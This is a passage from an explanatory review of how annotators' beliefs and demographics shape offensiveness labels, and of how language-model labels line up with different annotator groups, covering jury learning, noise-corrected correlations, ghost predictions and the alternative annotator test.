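Demographic groups may differ in their ratings because their members tend to hold different beliefs. If so, measuring the beliefs directly should work better. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at anyone. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including support for free speech, traditionalism, empathy and racist beliefs.

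For the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted ratings far better than race did. The correlation between racist beliefs and rated offensiveness was −0.51, so scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about 26 per cent of the variation in participants' average ratings. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. Because few participants were Black, this difference accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation. Conservative participants and those who scored high on racist beliefs were less likely to find the anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. A general difference in strictness can't explain this pattern, because a strict annotator would rate both kinds of post higher.

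The connection with racist beliefs arises partly because the scale and the posts cover some of the same opinions. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People seldom call a statement offensive if they agree with it. The finding is still useful, because ordinary demographic questions would not have revealed the difference.

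In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people per post, which is closer to how researchers build real datasets. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Each post's six raters were two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. A dataset builder who recruited without regard to politics could easily get a different mix, and therefore a different majority label.

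### What a group predicts about a person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing only an annotator's age, gender, race and education helps to predict the annotator's labels. They combined five datasets, on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,648 labels from 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to predict individual labels from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's demographics, or from the text and an identification number for the annotator.

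When the texts were new but the annotators were familiar, demographics improved the predictions a little and the annotator's number improved them much more. Using both made no substantial difference compared with using the number alone. When the annotators were also new, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Nearly all the apparent benefit for familiar annotators came from people with a combination of attributes that nobody else in the test shared. Because the combination identified one person, the model could learn that individual's habits. For annotators with common combinations, the attributes improved the model's results little or not at all.

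Other studies have reported similar findings. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in labels in every dataset. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which demographics, location, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for harmful posts about American elections. The strongest association was between political ideology and marking a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most others were around 0.1.

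These results need not conflict with the 900 significant differences that Giorgi and colleagues found, because a real difference between groups can be too small to predict much about any one member. Suppose members' average ratings centre on 2.8 in one group and 3.0 in another, and typically differ from their group's centre by a whole point. With 4,000 people in each group, the gap of 0.2 is about nine times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. Yet group membership explains only 1 per cent of the variation between people. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. It found no significant benefit from adding demographic groups to models that already learned from individual annotators.

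However, some of the group differences may not be real. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets on harmful language and gave each annotator a personal baseline, the "usual deviation" in the formula above. In the offensiveness dataset POPQUORN, differences by race and age were significant without these baselines, but none remained significant once they were added.

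The estimates barely changed in the reanalysis. The estimate for Black annotators stayed between 0.18 and 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The dataset has about 13,000 labels from only 262 people, and 50 ratings from one strict person are weak evidence that the person's group is strict. The reanalysis therefore shows that 262 people are too few to establish a group difference of that size, not that the difference is zero. The same doubt applies to *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, which had 34 workers.

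Maurer and colleagues also reanalysed part of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with 1,385 annotators, and again found no demographic attribute that mattered by itself. Age did matter in combination with politics. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. Averaging over all annotators would largely hide both effects. One apparent effect of religion arose because posts with many misspellings and slang words happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to mark those posts as not hateful.

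Annotators' demographics may matter more when the texts concern the group in question. Sap and colleagues chose posts about race, whereas general datasets contain many texts on which annotators' backgrounds make little difference. Maurer and colleagues studied online comments that people in several countries had rated for toxicity, and found signs that women gave higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. They suggest that dataset builders collect extra labels for such comments from women of varied backgrounds, instead of adding annotators evenly across the dataset.

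### Keeping the labels apart

Perspectivism is the view that people in different social positions can legitimately give different labels on subjective tasks. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) argues that a model should learn how readings are distributed across a population rather than a single consensus label. Perspectivists release every annotator's labels and train models on them separately, as Davani and colleagues do. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes several such methods, including one by Kanclerz and colleagues that learns a person's habits from a few labels on highly controversial texts.

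A platform still has to decide whether to remove a post. Jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, introduced, makes this decision without hiding the disagreement. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any new text.
2. Have the person running the system choose a jury, for example twelve seats with half for women.
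3. Fill the seats at random with annotators who fit, and average their predicted ratings.
4. Repeat this with many juries of the same composition and take the median result.

A jury's composition can decide its verdict. Annotators A, B and C rated the football post 1, 2 and 2, while D and E rated it 4 and 5. Suppose a jury has nine members who rate like A, B and C and three who rate like D and E. Its average is 2.4, below the cut-off of 3 for "offensive". With six of each, the average is 3.1 and the post counts as offensive. The system can also report the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

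Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries to judge toxic comments. Compared with the original dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

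The jurors never see the new post, so the verdict depends on how accurately their responses are predicted. Raising a rare group's share of the jury also gives great weight to the few members who happened to be in the dataset. And because demographics predict so little about people's views, reserving seats for a group doesn't guarantee that any particular view is represented. Gordon and colleagues partly allow for this by modelling individuals, so that two women on a jury can disagree.

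Coyne classes jury learning under authority because it concerns who should decide. But Coyne says the jury must be random or representative, and in this experiment a moderator picked it. A moderator who chooses jurors for their likely verdicts is using them to extend the moderator's own judgement.

Jury learning uses the recorded labels as they are, whereas reflexive annotating is meant to investigate what shaped them, by asking annotators as they work how their own position affects their judgement. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with 30 crowd workers, five of whom were also interviewed. The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlighted the passages that mattered, and tagged each passage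 with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reading.

Workers' tags changed with the text. One Black woman cited her gender when she objected to the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she objected to the other text. A fixed demographic form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity without linking either to a judgement. Another worker sincerely called the job advertisement "very fair" at first, but changed her mind when she noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people.

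Some workers found it painful to revisit such experiences, and others wrote almost nothing. The task took an average of 32 minutes for two texts. At £9 an hour, that comes to about £4.80 per person, which is far too expensive for a dataset of 100,000 posts. The study also had no comparison group, so a second reading alone might have changed some judgements.

*Activating the Annotator* did include a comparison group. Munir and colleagues had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm on a five-point scale. Before rating, 60 of them discussed a related situation with a chatbot, which drew out their own experience and wrote it up as a short narrative for them to keep beside them. This group gave higher harm ratings than the comparison group, averaging 3.12 against 2.78, and agreed with one another less. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.07 for the chatbot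 group and 0.11 for the comparison group. Both values are very low because the researchers had chosen posts likely to divide people.

The higher ratings might mean that the conversation reminded people of relevant experience, or only that they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Munir and colleagues think the fall in agreement counts against the second explanation, since a shared hint should have made people's ratings more alike. They also reject carelessness as the cause of the lower agreement, because people in this group didn't write shorter explanations or spend less time on each post. But a shared hint could still have lowered agreement. The comparison group used the bottom of the scale much more than the top, so a general push towards "harmful" could have spread the ratings more evenly.

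### When disagreement is error

Keeping every label also means keeping the mistakes. Orlikowski and colleagues list errors and deliberate sabotage among the causes of disagreement, alongside personal preference. Maurer and colleagues had to discard accounts whose stated characteristics changed between tasks, some of which almost certainly belonged to spammers. A model trained to reproduce each person's labels would also learn to imitate someone who clicked at random, and a perspectivist would be wrong to count those labels as a viewpoint.

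Error can't fully explain annotator disagreement, though. Gordon and colleagues cite an estimate that, on average, more than a third of annotators disagree with a "toxic" label even after researchers allow for noise. Keeping each annotator's label also makes errors easier to find, since a majority vote leaves no record of who was inconsistent.

If dataset builders try to remove errors by dropping annotators who often disagree with the majority, they will remove D and E, whose ratings are unusual but deliberate, along with careless annotators. Asking people to rate a few posts twice is a fairer test, since it compares each person's two ratings of the same post. D would pass, because D gives the football post a 4 both times.

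Asking annotators to rate an item twice doesn't catch every mistake. Someone who doesn't know that "presstitute" is an insult will rate it as harmless both times, and someone who consistently misreads the scale will also repeat their mistake. Explaining the word or the scale should change those ratings, but it wouldn't change D's rating of 4 for the football post, because D already understands it. Researchers can only try this while the annotators are available, though, and most datasets contain only the ratings.

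Quality checks would not remove the participants who scored high on racist beliefs and saw little wrong with the anti-Black posts. They may have been attentive and consistent, and have understood the question. A survey of what Americans find offensive needs their ratings, but a platform that bans racist posts would judge the same ratings to be biased under its policy.

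## Which annotators a model agrees with

A model that gives the football post a 2 agrees exactly with two of the five annotators. If it kept agreeing with the same people over hundreds of posts, and those people were mostly young or mostly white, its group alignment (how closely its labels match those of a given demographic group) would be higher for that group than for others. In opinion surveys, models tend to give answers closer to those of educated people. Their labels may not show the same pattern, because people who disagree about immigration policy may still agree about which posts are insults.

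### Volunteers from 87 countries

Santy and colleagues compared models with a much wider range of people than paid crowd work usually reaches. They took 300 texts from each of two existing datasets, favouring texts likely to divide opinion. The Social Chemistry texts describe everyday behaviour, such as "Questioning your sexual orientation", and annotators rate how acceptable the behaviour is. The Dynahate texts are posts that may or may not be hate speech.

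The researchers put the texts on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments without pay. In return, volunteers could see how their judgements compared with those of AI systems and of people like themselves. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had supplied 16,299 labels. Each volunteer labelled only some of the texts, on average about 18 for acceptability or 10 for hate speech.

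For each text, Santy and colleagues averaged the ratings from one group, such as women or people with PhDs. They then correlated these averages with the dataset's existing labels and, separately, with a model's outputs. On a scale where negative numbers mean "bad", women gave "Telling a woman what to do" an average of −1.33, while men gave it −0.38. A model that calls this behaviour bad is closer to the women on that text, and the correlation combines such comparisons across all the texts into one number.

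The following are some of GPT-4's results on social acceptability. Volunteers are grouped by the region where they had lived longest, and alpha measures how much volunteers from the same region agreed with one another.

| Region | Labels | Alpha | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
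| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| West South Asia | 413 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| African Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Several of GPT-4's acceptability results fit this conclusion. Its correlation was 0.70 with white volunteers and 0.57 with Black volunteers. It was 0.69 with college-educated volunteers and 0.59 with those who had not reached high school.

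Other results fit it badly. GPT-4 matched volunteers from Confucian countries as well as it matched English speakers on acceptability, and better on hate speech (0.52 against 0.41). Delphi, a model built for moral judgements, correlated more strongly with people from the Baltic countries (0.72) than with those from English-speaking ones (0.61). Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, matched white volunteers less well than it matched those of any other ethnic group. The gap of 0.27 between English-speaking and Latin American volunteers also seems too large for a simple contrast between the West and the rest, given how well the Confucian countries scored.

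### What a small group does to a correlation

The label counts in the second column of the table may be part of the explanation. English-speaking volunteers supplied between 27 and 28 acceptability labels per text, while Latin Americans supplied fewer than one.

An average of many ratings is steadier than a single rating. Call the variation in a group's typical rating from text to text the signal, and the variation of individual ratings around what is typical for a text the noise. If k people in the group rate each text, then

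measured correlation = true correlation × √(k / (k + noise/signal))

where both noise and signal are variances. Suppose a model's true correlation with two groups is 0.8, and noise equals signal. With one rater per text, the measured correlation is 0.8 × √(1/2), or about 0.57. With 27 raters it is 0.8 × √(27/28), or about 0.79. The model would appear to favour the larger group by a wide margin when it favours neither.

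Noise equal to signal is a realistic assumption here, since it corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.5 and the English-speaking volunteers' alpha was 0.51. Santy and colleagues don't adjust their correlations for the number of raters. They apply a strict correction for testing many groups at once and warn that results for small groups may not generalise, but neither step corrects for noise lowering the small groups' scores.

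The age groups show how much this can matter. Volunteers in their thirties had a correlation of 0.66 with the dataset, below the 0.74 for volunteers in their twenties, even though the original Social Chemistry annotators were largely in their thirties. But volunteers in their twenties had supplied 4,066 labels, or about 13.6 per text, while those in their thirties had supplied only 870, or 2.9 per text. Dividing each correlation by the corresponding square root gives 0.77 for both groups, which removes the apparent preference for younger people.

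The same kind of correction is less conclusive for Latin Americans. With each region's own alpha, the English-speaking correlation with GPT-4 rises from 0.74 to about 0.75. The Latin American correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.82 if each text had one Latin American rater, or to 0.67 if each had two, so whether Latin Americans are closer to GPT-4 than English speakers depends on the number of raters. For the African Islamic countries, which have an alpha of 0.20, assuming one rater per text gives a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible. An alpha based on so few overlapping ratings is too uncertain to support a correction.

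That low alpha may also be due more to the category than to GPT-4. The category covers many countries, and their people may not share a view on these texts. If they don't, no model could match the group well.

Non-binary volunteers agreed less than men and women did with nearly every dataset and model. They supplied 858 acceptability labels, while men and women each supplied more than 4,000. If the labels contained as much noise as signal, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.69 for non-binary people and 0.77 for the other two groups. Some of the difference that Santy and colleagues found would therefore appear even if a model matched all three groups equally. Their conclusion that these systems further marginalise non-binary people may still be right, but this difference is weak evidence for it.

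Having few rated texts causes a different problem, because it scatters the results in both directions. On hate speech, GPT-4's correlation was 0.75 with residents of Baltic countries and 0.42 with residents of English-speaking countries, but the Baltic figure is based on only 14 labels. Even if each label concerned a different text, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.92. GPT-4's highest correlation with any age group was 0.85, with people in their seventies, based on 24 labels.

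Movva, Koh and Pierson, in *Annotation alignment*, used a dataset with the opposite balance, few texts but many raters for each. In it, 112 people from ten combinations of race and gender rated the safety of each of 350 conversations between users and chatbots. That gives about 11 raters per group for every conversation, which removes most of the rating noise. GPT-4's correlation with the average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator. With only 350 conversations, however, the 0.59 is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. Movva and colleagues couldn't establish whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others, and concluded that this would take larger datasets.

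A model can beat the median annotator in this way without being a better judge of safety. When people's ratings vary as widely as they did for the football post, a model that reliably gives ratings near the middle will be closer to the average than most individuals are, including those who have thought hardest about the post.

### The same test on five datasets

Earlier studies of offensive language disagreed about which annotators models match. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, some found models closest to white people and to women, while others found the racial difference but not the gender difference. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether any pattern recurs across datasets. They combined five datasets with about 220,000 labels in total, including the hate speech labels from NLPositionality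 and those from the second study by Sap and colleagues.

They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B, a small open-weight model. Each received the question that the human annotators had answered, along with a request to explain its rating briefly. The prompts described no identity for the model to adopt. As in NLPositionality, the researchers averaged each group's ratings of a post and correlated the averages with the model's labels. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

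| Dataset | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

All three models matched women slightly better than men in four datasets and men slightly better in the fifth. Since the models stayed the same while the posts and annotators changed, the reversal probably comes from the datasets. The results for Hispanic annotators also varied by dataset. GPT-4o mini matched them a little better than white annotators in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but less well in the two other datasets that identify them.

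Only the gap between white and Black annotators was in the same direction everywhere. It also appeared when Alipour and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets. Claude's correlation on POPQUORN was 0.64 with white annotators and 0.40 with Black annotators.

However, white annotators outnumber Black annotators in all five datasets, and this alone would make a model's measured correlation with white annotators higher. In the study by Sap and colleagues, each post had four white raters and two Black ones. If each rating is equal parts signal and noise, and a model's true correlation with both groups is 0.89, the measured correlations should be 0.80 for white raters and 0.73 for Black raters. GPT-4o mini's were 0.80 and 0.72. In POPQUORN, white annotators outnumber Black ones by about six to one, and each post has about eight labels. With six white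 raters and one Black rater on every post, equal true correlations could be measured as 0.67 and 0.51. The measured correlation with Black annotators was 0.42, so on this rough calculation unequal numbers would account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

Alipour and colleagues checked their results by resampling the annotations 1,000 times. This shows how much a gap would vary with a different draw of labels, but it doesn't correct for the imbalance in the original annotations, because every resample repeats it.

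The NLPositionality data are another reason for caution. On these posts, GPT-4o mini's correlations with white and Black volunteers differ by 0.25. Santy and colleagues found a difference of only 0.01 for GPT-4, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.37. The two analyses used different prompts, and Alipour and colleagues kept only 4,417 of the 5,005 labels, so the contrast can't be attributed to the models alone. The earlier study also contradicts the later one less sharply than it may seem to. Alipour and colleagues cite its finding that GPT-4 matched Asian Americans best on hate speech, but the correlation with Asian volunteers was 0.39, only 0.01 higher than with white volunteers.

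### Difficulty, strictness and agreement within a group

A model can agree less with one group of annotators than with another for reasons unrelated to the annotators' views. Suppose a model gives the same label as any annotator 80 per cent of the time on easy posts and 40 per cent of the time on hard ones, whoever the annotator is. If three-quarters of the posts that group A labelled were easy, the model matches A 70 per cent of the time. If only a quarter of the posts that group B labelled were easy, it matches B 50 per cent of the time. The 20-point gap comes entirely from which posts each group received. Difficulty is a confounder here, something that differs between the groups and also affects how often the model matches them.

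To allow for this, Alipour and colleagues analysed individual labels instead of group averages, which also avoids the problem of unequal averages. They used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, to predict whether a model would give exactly the same label as a particular annotator. About 60 per cent of labels matched.

Their first regression used the annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset the label came from. Its fit was 0.015 for GPT-4o mini, on a scale where 0 means that the factors don't help to predict a match at all. Even that tiny figure includes the differences between datasets, so gender and ethnicity contribute less still. The second regression added these factors:

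- Difficulty: how evenly a post's labels spread over the available options. The football post, with ratings of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, is nearly as difficult as a five-point scale allows, and a post that everyone rates 1 is as easy as possible.
- Sensitivity: how high an annotator's rating ranks among the ratings of the same post. D and E are the most sensitive annotators of the football post.
- Agreement: how close an annotator's label is to the average for their own gender, and separately for their own ethnic group.
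- The annotator's label itself, to allow for a model's general tendency to choose high or low ratings.

The fit rose to 0.213. Matches were less common on difficult posts and more common for sensitive annotators and for those who agreed with their group. For Gemini the fit rose from 0.010 to 0.166, and for Solar from 0.016 to 0.288.

Difficulty had a far stronger effect than any demographic attribute. The odds of a match with GPT-4o mini were more than 80 per cent lower for a post one standard deviation above average difficulty than for a post one standard deviation below it. The odds were 11 per cent lower for Black annotators than for white annotators, which at the average match rate means roughly 57 matches in 100 instead of 60.

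Some of this effect is arithmetic, because a model that gives the football post one rating can match at most two of the five annotators, whereas on a unanimous post it can match all five. Item difficulty would therefore lower exact agreement for any labeller, human or machine. The difficulty measure also ignores the order of the scale, so a post with two 1s and two 2s counts as no less difficult than one with two 1s and two 5s. Including the annotator's own label raises the fit too, since a model that favours certain labels will match people who use them, so difficulty, sensitivity and group agreement can't account for all of the increase from 0.015 to 0.213.

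Difficulty and the other added factors predict whether a given label will match GPT-4o mini's much better than race does, but they don't explain the gap between Black and white annotators. If they did, the gap should shrink when they are added to the regression. Instead, the coefficient for Black annotators, which is negative because they match less often than white annotators, went from −0.071 to −0.118. The added factors had masked part of the gap. For Asian annotators, the gap did shrink, with the coefficient going from −0.175 to −0.127.

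Gemini is the exception. Its coefficient for Black annotators was −0.035 at first and −0.025 with the added factors, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Solar's went from −0.073 to −0.177. Two of the three models therefore show a small gap on individual labels that remains with the controls.

On individual labels, GPT-4o mini was also slightly further from Asian annotators than from Black ones, which one would not expect from the correlations on several datasets. But half of the labels in the regression come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and another two-fifths from Measuring Hate Speech. The regression allows each dataset its own overall rate of agreement but estimates a single effect for each group across all datasets, so those two largely determine it.

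Alipour and colleagues conclude that models match white annotators better than Black ones, and they warn against treating the other patterns as general. They seem right about the direction of the gap, but its apparent size depends on the measure. For the same model, the gap is 0.25 on a correlation scale, which looks serious, and three matches in 100, which looks minor. Neither figure is a mistake, because they measure different things, and the correlation is sensitive to the number of raters.

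### Does a model have a default identity?

Some researchers describe group alignment as a kind of default identity. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) uses POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness to examine which human annotators GPT-4o and Claude resemble when the prompt assigns the models no gender, race or age. According to Alipour and colleagues' summary, the models' unprompted labels were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black annotators.

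Schäfer and colleagues drew three human labels at random for each text, which left 4,500 labels for offensiveness and 11,151 for politeness. This stops heavily labelled texts from dominating the result, but it doesn't balance the annotator groups. Black annotators supply about 13 per cent of the offensiveness labels, so roughly two-thirds of the texts in that data will have no Black annotator among their three.

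The researchers also had to decide what counts as giving a model no identity. One version of their prompt only asks for a rating. Another tells the model that it is a person "of any gender, any race, any age". A human reader would see that neither version specifies an identity, but the second draws attention to demographics, so a model might respond to it differently.

For comparison, Schäfer and colleagues wrote placebo prompts, which give the model irrelevant facts such as a height, zodiac sign, favourite colour and house number. Any addition to a prompt can change some labels. If telling a model that it lives at number 45 moves its ratings as much as telling it that it is a 45-year-old man, the effect of the second prompt is not evidence of how the model represents men of that age. Unlike some earlier researchers, they found notable effects of gender, race and age.

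A model can agree most with one group without having anything like that group's identity. If four-fifths of a population is white, the most common label overall will usually also be the most common among white annotators. A model that always gives that label will therefore match white annotators best, even though it has none of the experiences or concepts that led them to their ratings. The same model tested on annotators from Lagos might not match any group especially well. Alipour and colleagues make a related point when they warn against treating models as people and against treating annotators only as examples of their race.

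POPQUORN may also understate how much members of a group vary. To remove people who answered at random, it excludes annotators with low estimated competence, as calculated by a program called MACE. This filter can also remove people like D and E. If the excluded views were more common in one group than in another, the remaining members would give a misleading picture of which views the model had failed to match.

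### Labels that no annotator gave

A model can also give a label that no human annotator chose. If it rated the football post 3, it would be close to the average of 2.8, but none of the five annotators chose 3. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) calls such a label a ghost prediction and measures the share of texts on which a model makes one.

The frequency of ghost predictions depends heavily on how many people label each text. In one of the four datasets that Lai and colleagues used, each message has about 32 labels, and annotators together use 92 per cent of the options on an average message. A program choosing labels at random would produce a ghost prediction 8 per cent of the time. In another dataset, with about six labels per text, annotators use 35 per cent of the options, and random choice would produce ghosts 65 per cent of the time. Ghost rates from two datasets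 therefore can't be compared directly, and a ghost on a text with few labels may only mean that nobody who would have agreed was asked.

Lai and colleagues use ghost predictions to examine which people a model resembles. Their method starts from the non-conformity score, which measures how unusual a label is according to the model's probabilities, compared with a set of examples held back for calibration. In a common version, the score is 1 minus the probability the model gives the label. If a model gives the football post a 60 per cent chance of being a 2 and a 3 per cent chance of being a 5, an annotator who chose 2 gets a score of 0.40, and one who chose 5 gets 0.97.

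Lai and colleagues summarise each annotator's scores by their quartiles, the three values that divide the sorted scores into four equal parts, so that they can compare people who labelled different texts. They summarise the model in the same way, using only its ghost predictions, and call these three numbers the ghost annotator. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the ghost annotator and each human annotator's quartiles, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers are in the same proportions.

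Two annotators can have similar profiles without agreeing with each other. Suppose that for every post a model gives a probability of 50 per cent to a rating of 3, and 25 per cent each to 1 and 5. An annotator who rates everything 1 and another who rates everything 5 both have a score of 0.75 on every post, so their profiles are identical even though they never agree. The quartiles measure how far annotators depart from the model's predictions, but not in which direction.

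Cosine similarity discards more information. An annotator with quartiles of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a similarity of 1 to an annotator with quartiles of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, because the proportions are the same, although the second annotator's labels are twice as unusual to the model. Lai and colleagues say that the ghost annotator is a geometric summary, not a real or simulated person, and that their scores show statistical mismatch but not its cause. But they describe the method both as finding the groups that a model is most similar to and as finding the moderators it least resembles. A high similarity doesn't straightforwardly support either description, because the model's profile comes only from texts on which it agreed with nobody.

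Lai and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models, with between one and eight billion parameters. All four became less certain as annotators disagreed more, so the texts that divide people are also hard for the models. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they made ghost predictions, which are labels that no human had chosen. Someone who checks only a model's uncertain labels would miss the ghost predictions it made confidently.

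Lai and colleagues also report that all four models diverged consistently from certain groups, including annotators from sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest that the models' pretraining texts share a bias towards majority cultures. The first claim needs evidence that these annotators' actual labels differ from the models' more often than other annotators' labels do on the same texts. The second needs a comparison of models with different pretraining texts, and four small models from two families allow only a limited comparison.

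### What a sound test would need

These studies conflict partly because they measure agreement differently. A group that rates every post one point below a model correlates perfectly with it but never matches it exactly. Conversely, if a model rates four posts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a group's typical ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 2, they match on three of the four posts but the correlation is only 0.13. In the study by Alipour and colleagues, the two kinds of measure gave different results for gender. Correlations were higher with women's ratings than with men's in four of five datasets, but in the regression on individual labels, GPT-4o mini matched women slightly less often than men. Also reporting the average difference between a model's ratings and a group's would show whether the model is stricter, more lenient, or orders the posts differently.

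Other conflicts arise because datasets differ in their posts, instructions and mixture of annotators, and because the number of raters differs between groups. A good test would therefore have equal numbers of raters from both groups label every post under the same instructions. With an existing dataset, researchers can partly approximate this by repeatedly drawing the same number of raters at random from each group, although they lose the posts that nobody in the smaller group labelled.

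They would also need to know how well the members of each group agree with one another. If Black annotators often disagree about a set of posts, a model's poor match with the group is unsurprising. Alipour and colleagues compared models with individual humans by leaving out one annotator at a time and measuring how well that person matched the rest. The models did better than the individual annotators on three of the five datasets. Repeating this comparison within each group would give every group its own benchmark.

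The choice of posts also affects whether a study detects a slant towards one group. Most of the variation in labels comes from the texts. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues attribute about 8 per cent of the variation in sexism labels to demographics, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics help little in predicting a new annotator's labels. A model can hardly favour one group's labels on posts that both groups label alike, so any slant will be easiest to find on posts that divide them, such as harmless posts in African American English that some white annotators call toxic. An average over thousands of ordinary insults could conceal it. A result from divisive posts would apply only to posts of that kind, and the researchers would have to say so.

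Researchers would have to repeat the test with several prompts, several datasets and current models, since all the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. They would also need many more annotators. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 57 matches in 100, they would need about 4,200 independent labels from each group. But labels from the same person are not independent, since a strict annotator tends to be strict throughout. If each person labels 50 posts, even a correlation of 0.05 between that person's matches more than triples the number of labels needed, to about 14,600 from some 290 people in each group. The POPQUORN data that Alipour and colleagues used come from a total of 243 people.

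## Model and human biases compared on the same texts

Whether a model is more biased than people depends partly on whether it is compared with one person or with the average of several. Five people rated the football post 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, and the model rated it 2. If the mean of the five ratings, 2.8, is the standard, the model is off by 0.8. Two annotators are off by the same amount and the other three by more, so the model does at least as well as any individual. It might still do worse than the average of five new annotators, because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks.

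A model can also label a whole collection, so any bias it has can affect all of it. Each annotator in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus labelled only about 17 of its 39,565 posts, so one unusually strict person had very little effect. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for people to label 5,000 German TikTok comments and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974.

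### Bias and noise

Measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues apply to model annotators, separates systematic error from random error. Systematic error, or bias, makes a measurement less valid. Random error makes it less reliable, because repeating the measurement gives a different result. The average of a labeller's squared errors splits exactly into these two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

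Suppose a written policy settles the right rating for every post. A model rates every post exactly 0.5 too high, so its average squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. An annotator is right on average, but their ratings scatter around the right one with a standard deviation of 1, so their average squared error is 1.0. If several such annotators work independently, averaging their ratings divides this error by the number of annotators. The averaged rating has an error of 0.5 with two annotators, 0.25 with four, which equals the model's, and 0.2 with five.

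The model does better than any one of these annotators, although it is biased and they are not. If the annotators instead share a bias and all tend to rate posts 0.5 too high, the error of their average rating is 0.25 plus 1 divided by their number, and no panel of them, however large, will do better than the model.

How the labels are used determines which kind of error does more harm. A researcher who wants the average offensiveness of 10,000 posts could collect one rating of each from unbiased annotators. The noise would mostly cancel out, leaving the average typically off by only 0.01, while the model's average would still be off by 0.5. Or suppose a platform removes posts rated 3 or higher. If the model gives 3.2 to a post that the policy puts at 2.7, the platform wrongly removes every post like it. If the platform relied on a single annotator instead, it would wrongly remove about 38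 per cent of them, at random.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Often no policy supplies the right rating, and nobody can calculate these errors. Researchers can still find out whether a model agrees with a group better than the group's own members do. They leave out one annotator at a time and compare both that person and the model with everyone else. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a formal test of whether a model can stand in for annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts, and it works as follows:

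1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, measure how close that person's label is to the other annotators' labels, and how close the model's label is. With categories, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same label. With ratings, square the gap to each of the other ratings, average the squares and take the square root. A smaller result means a closer match.
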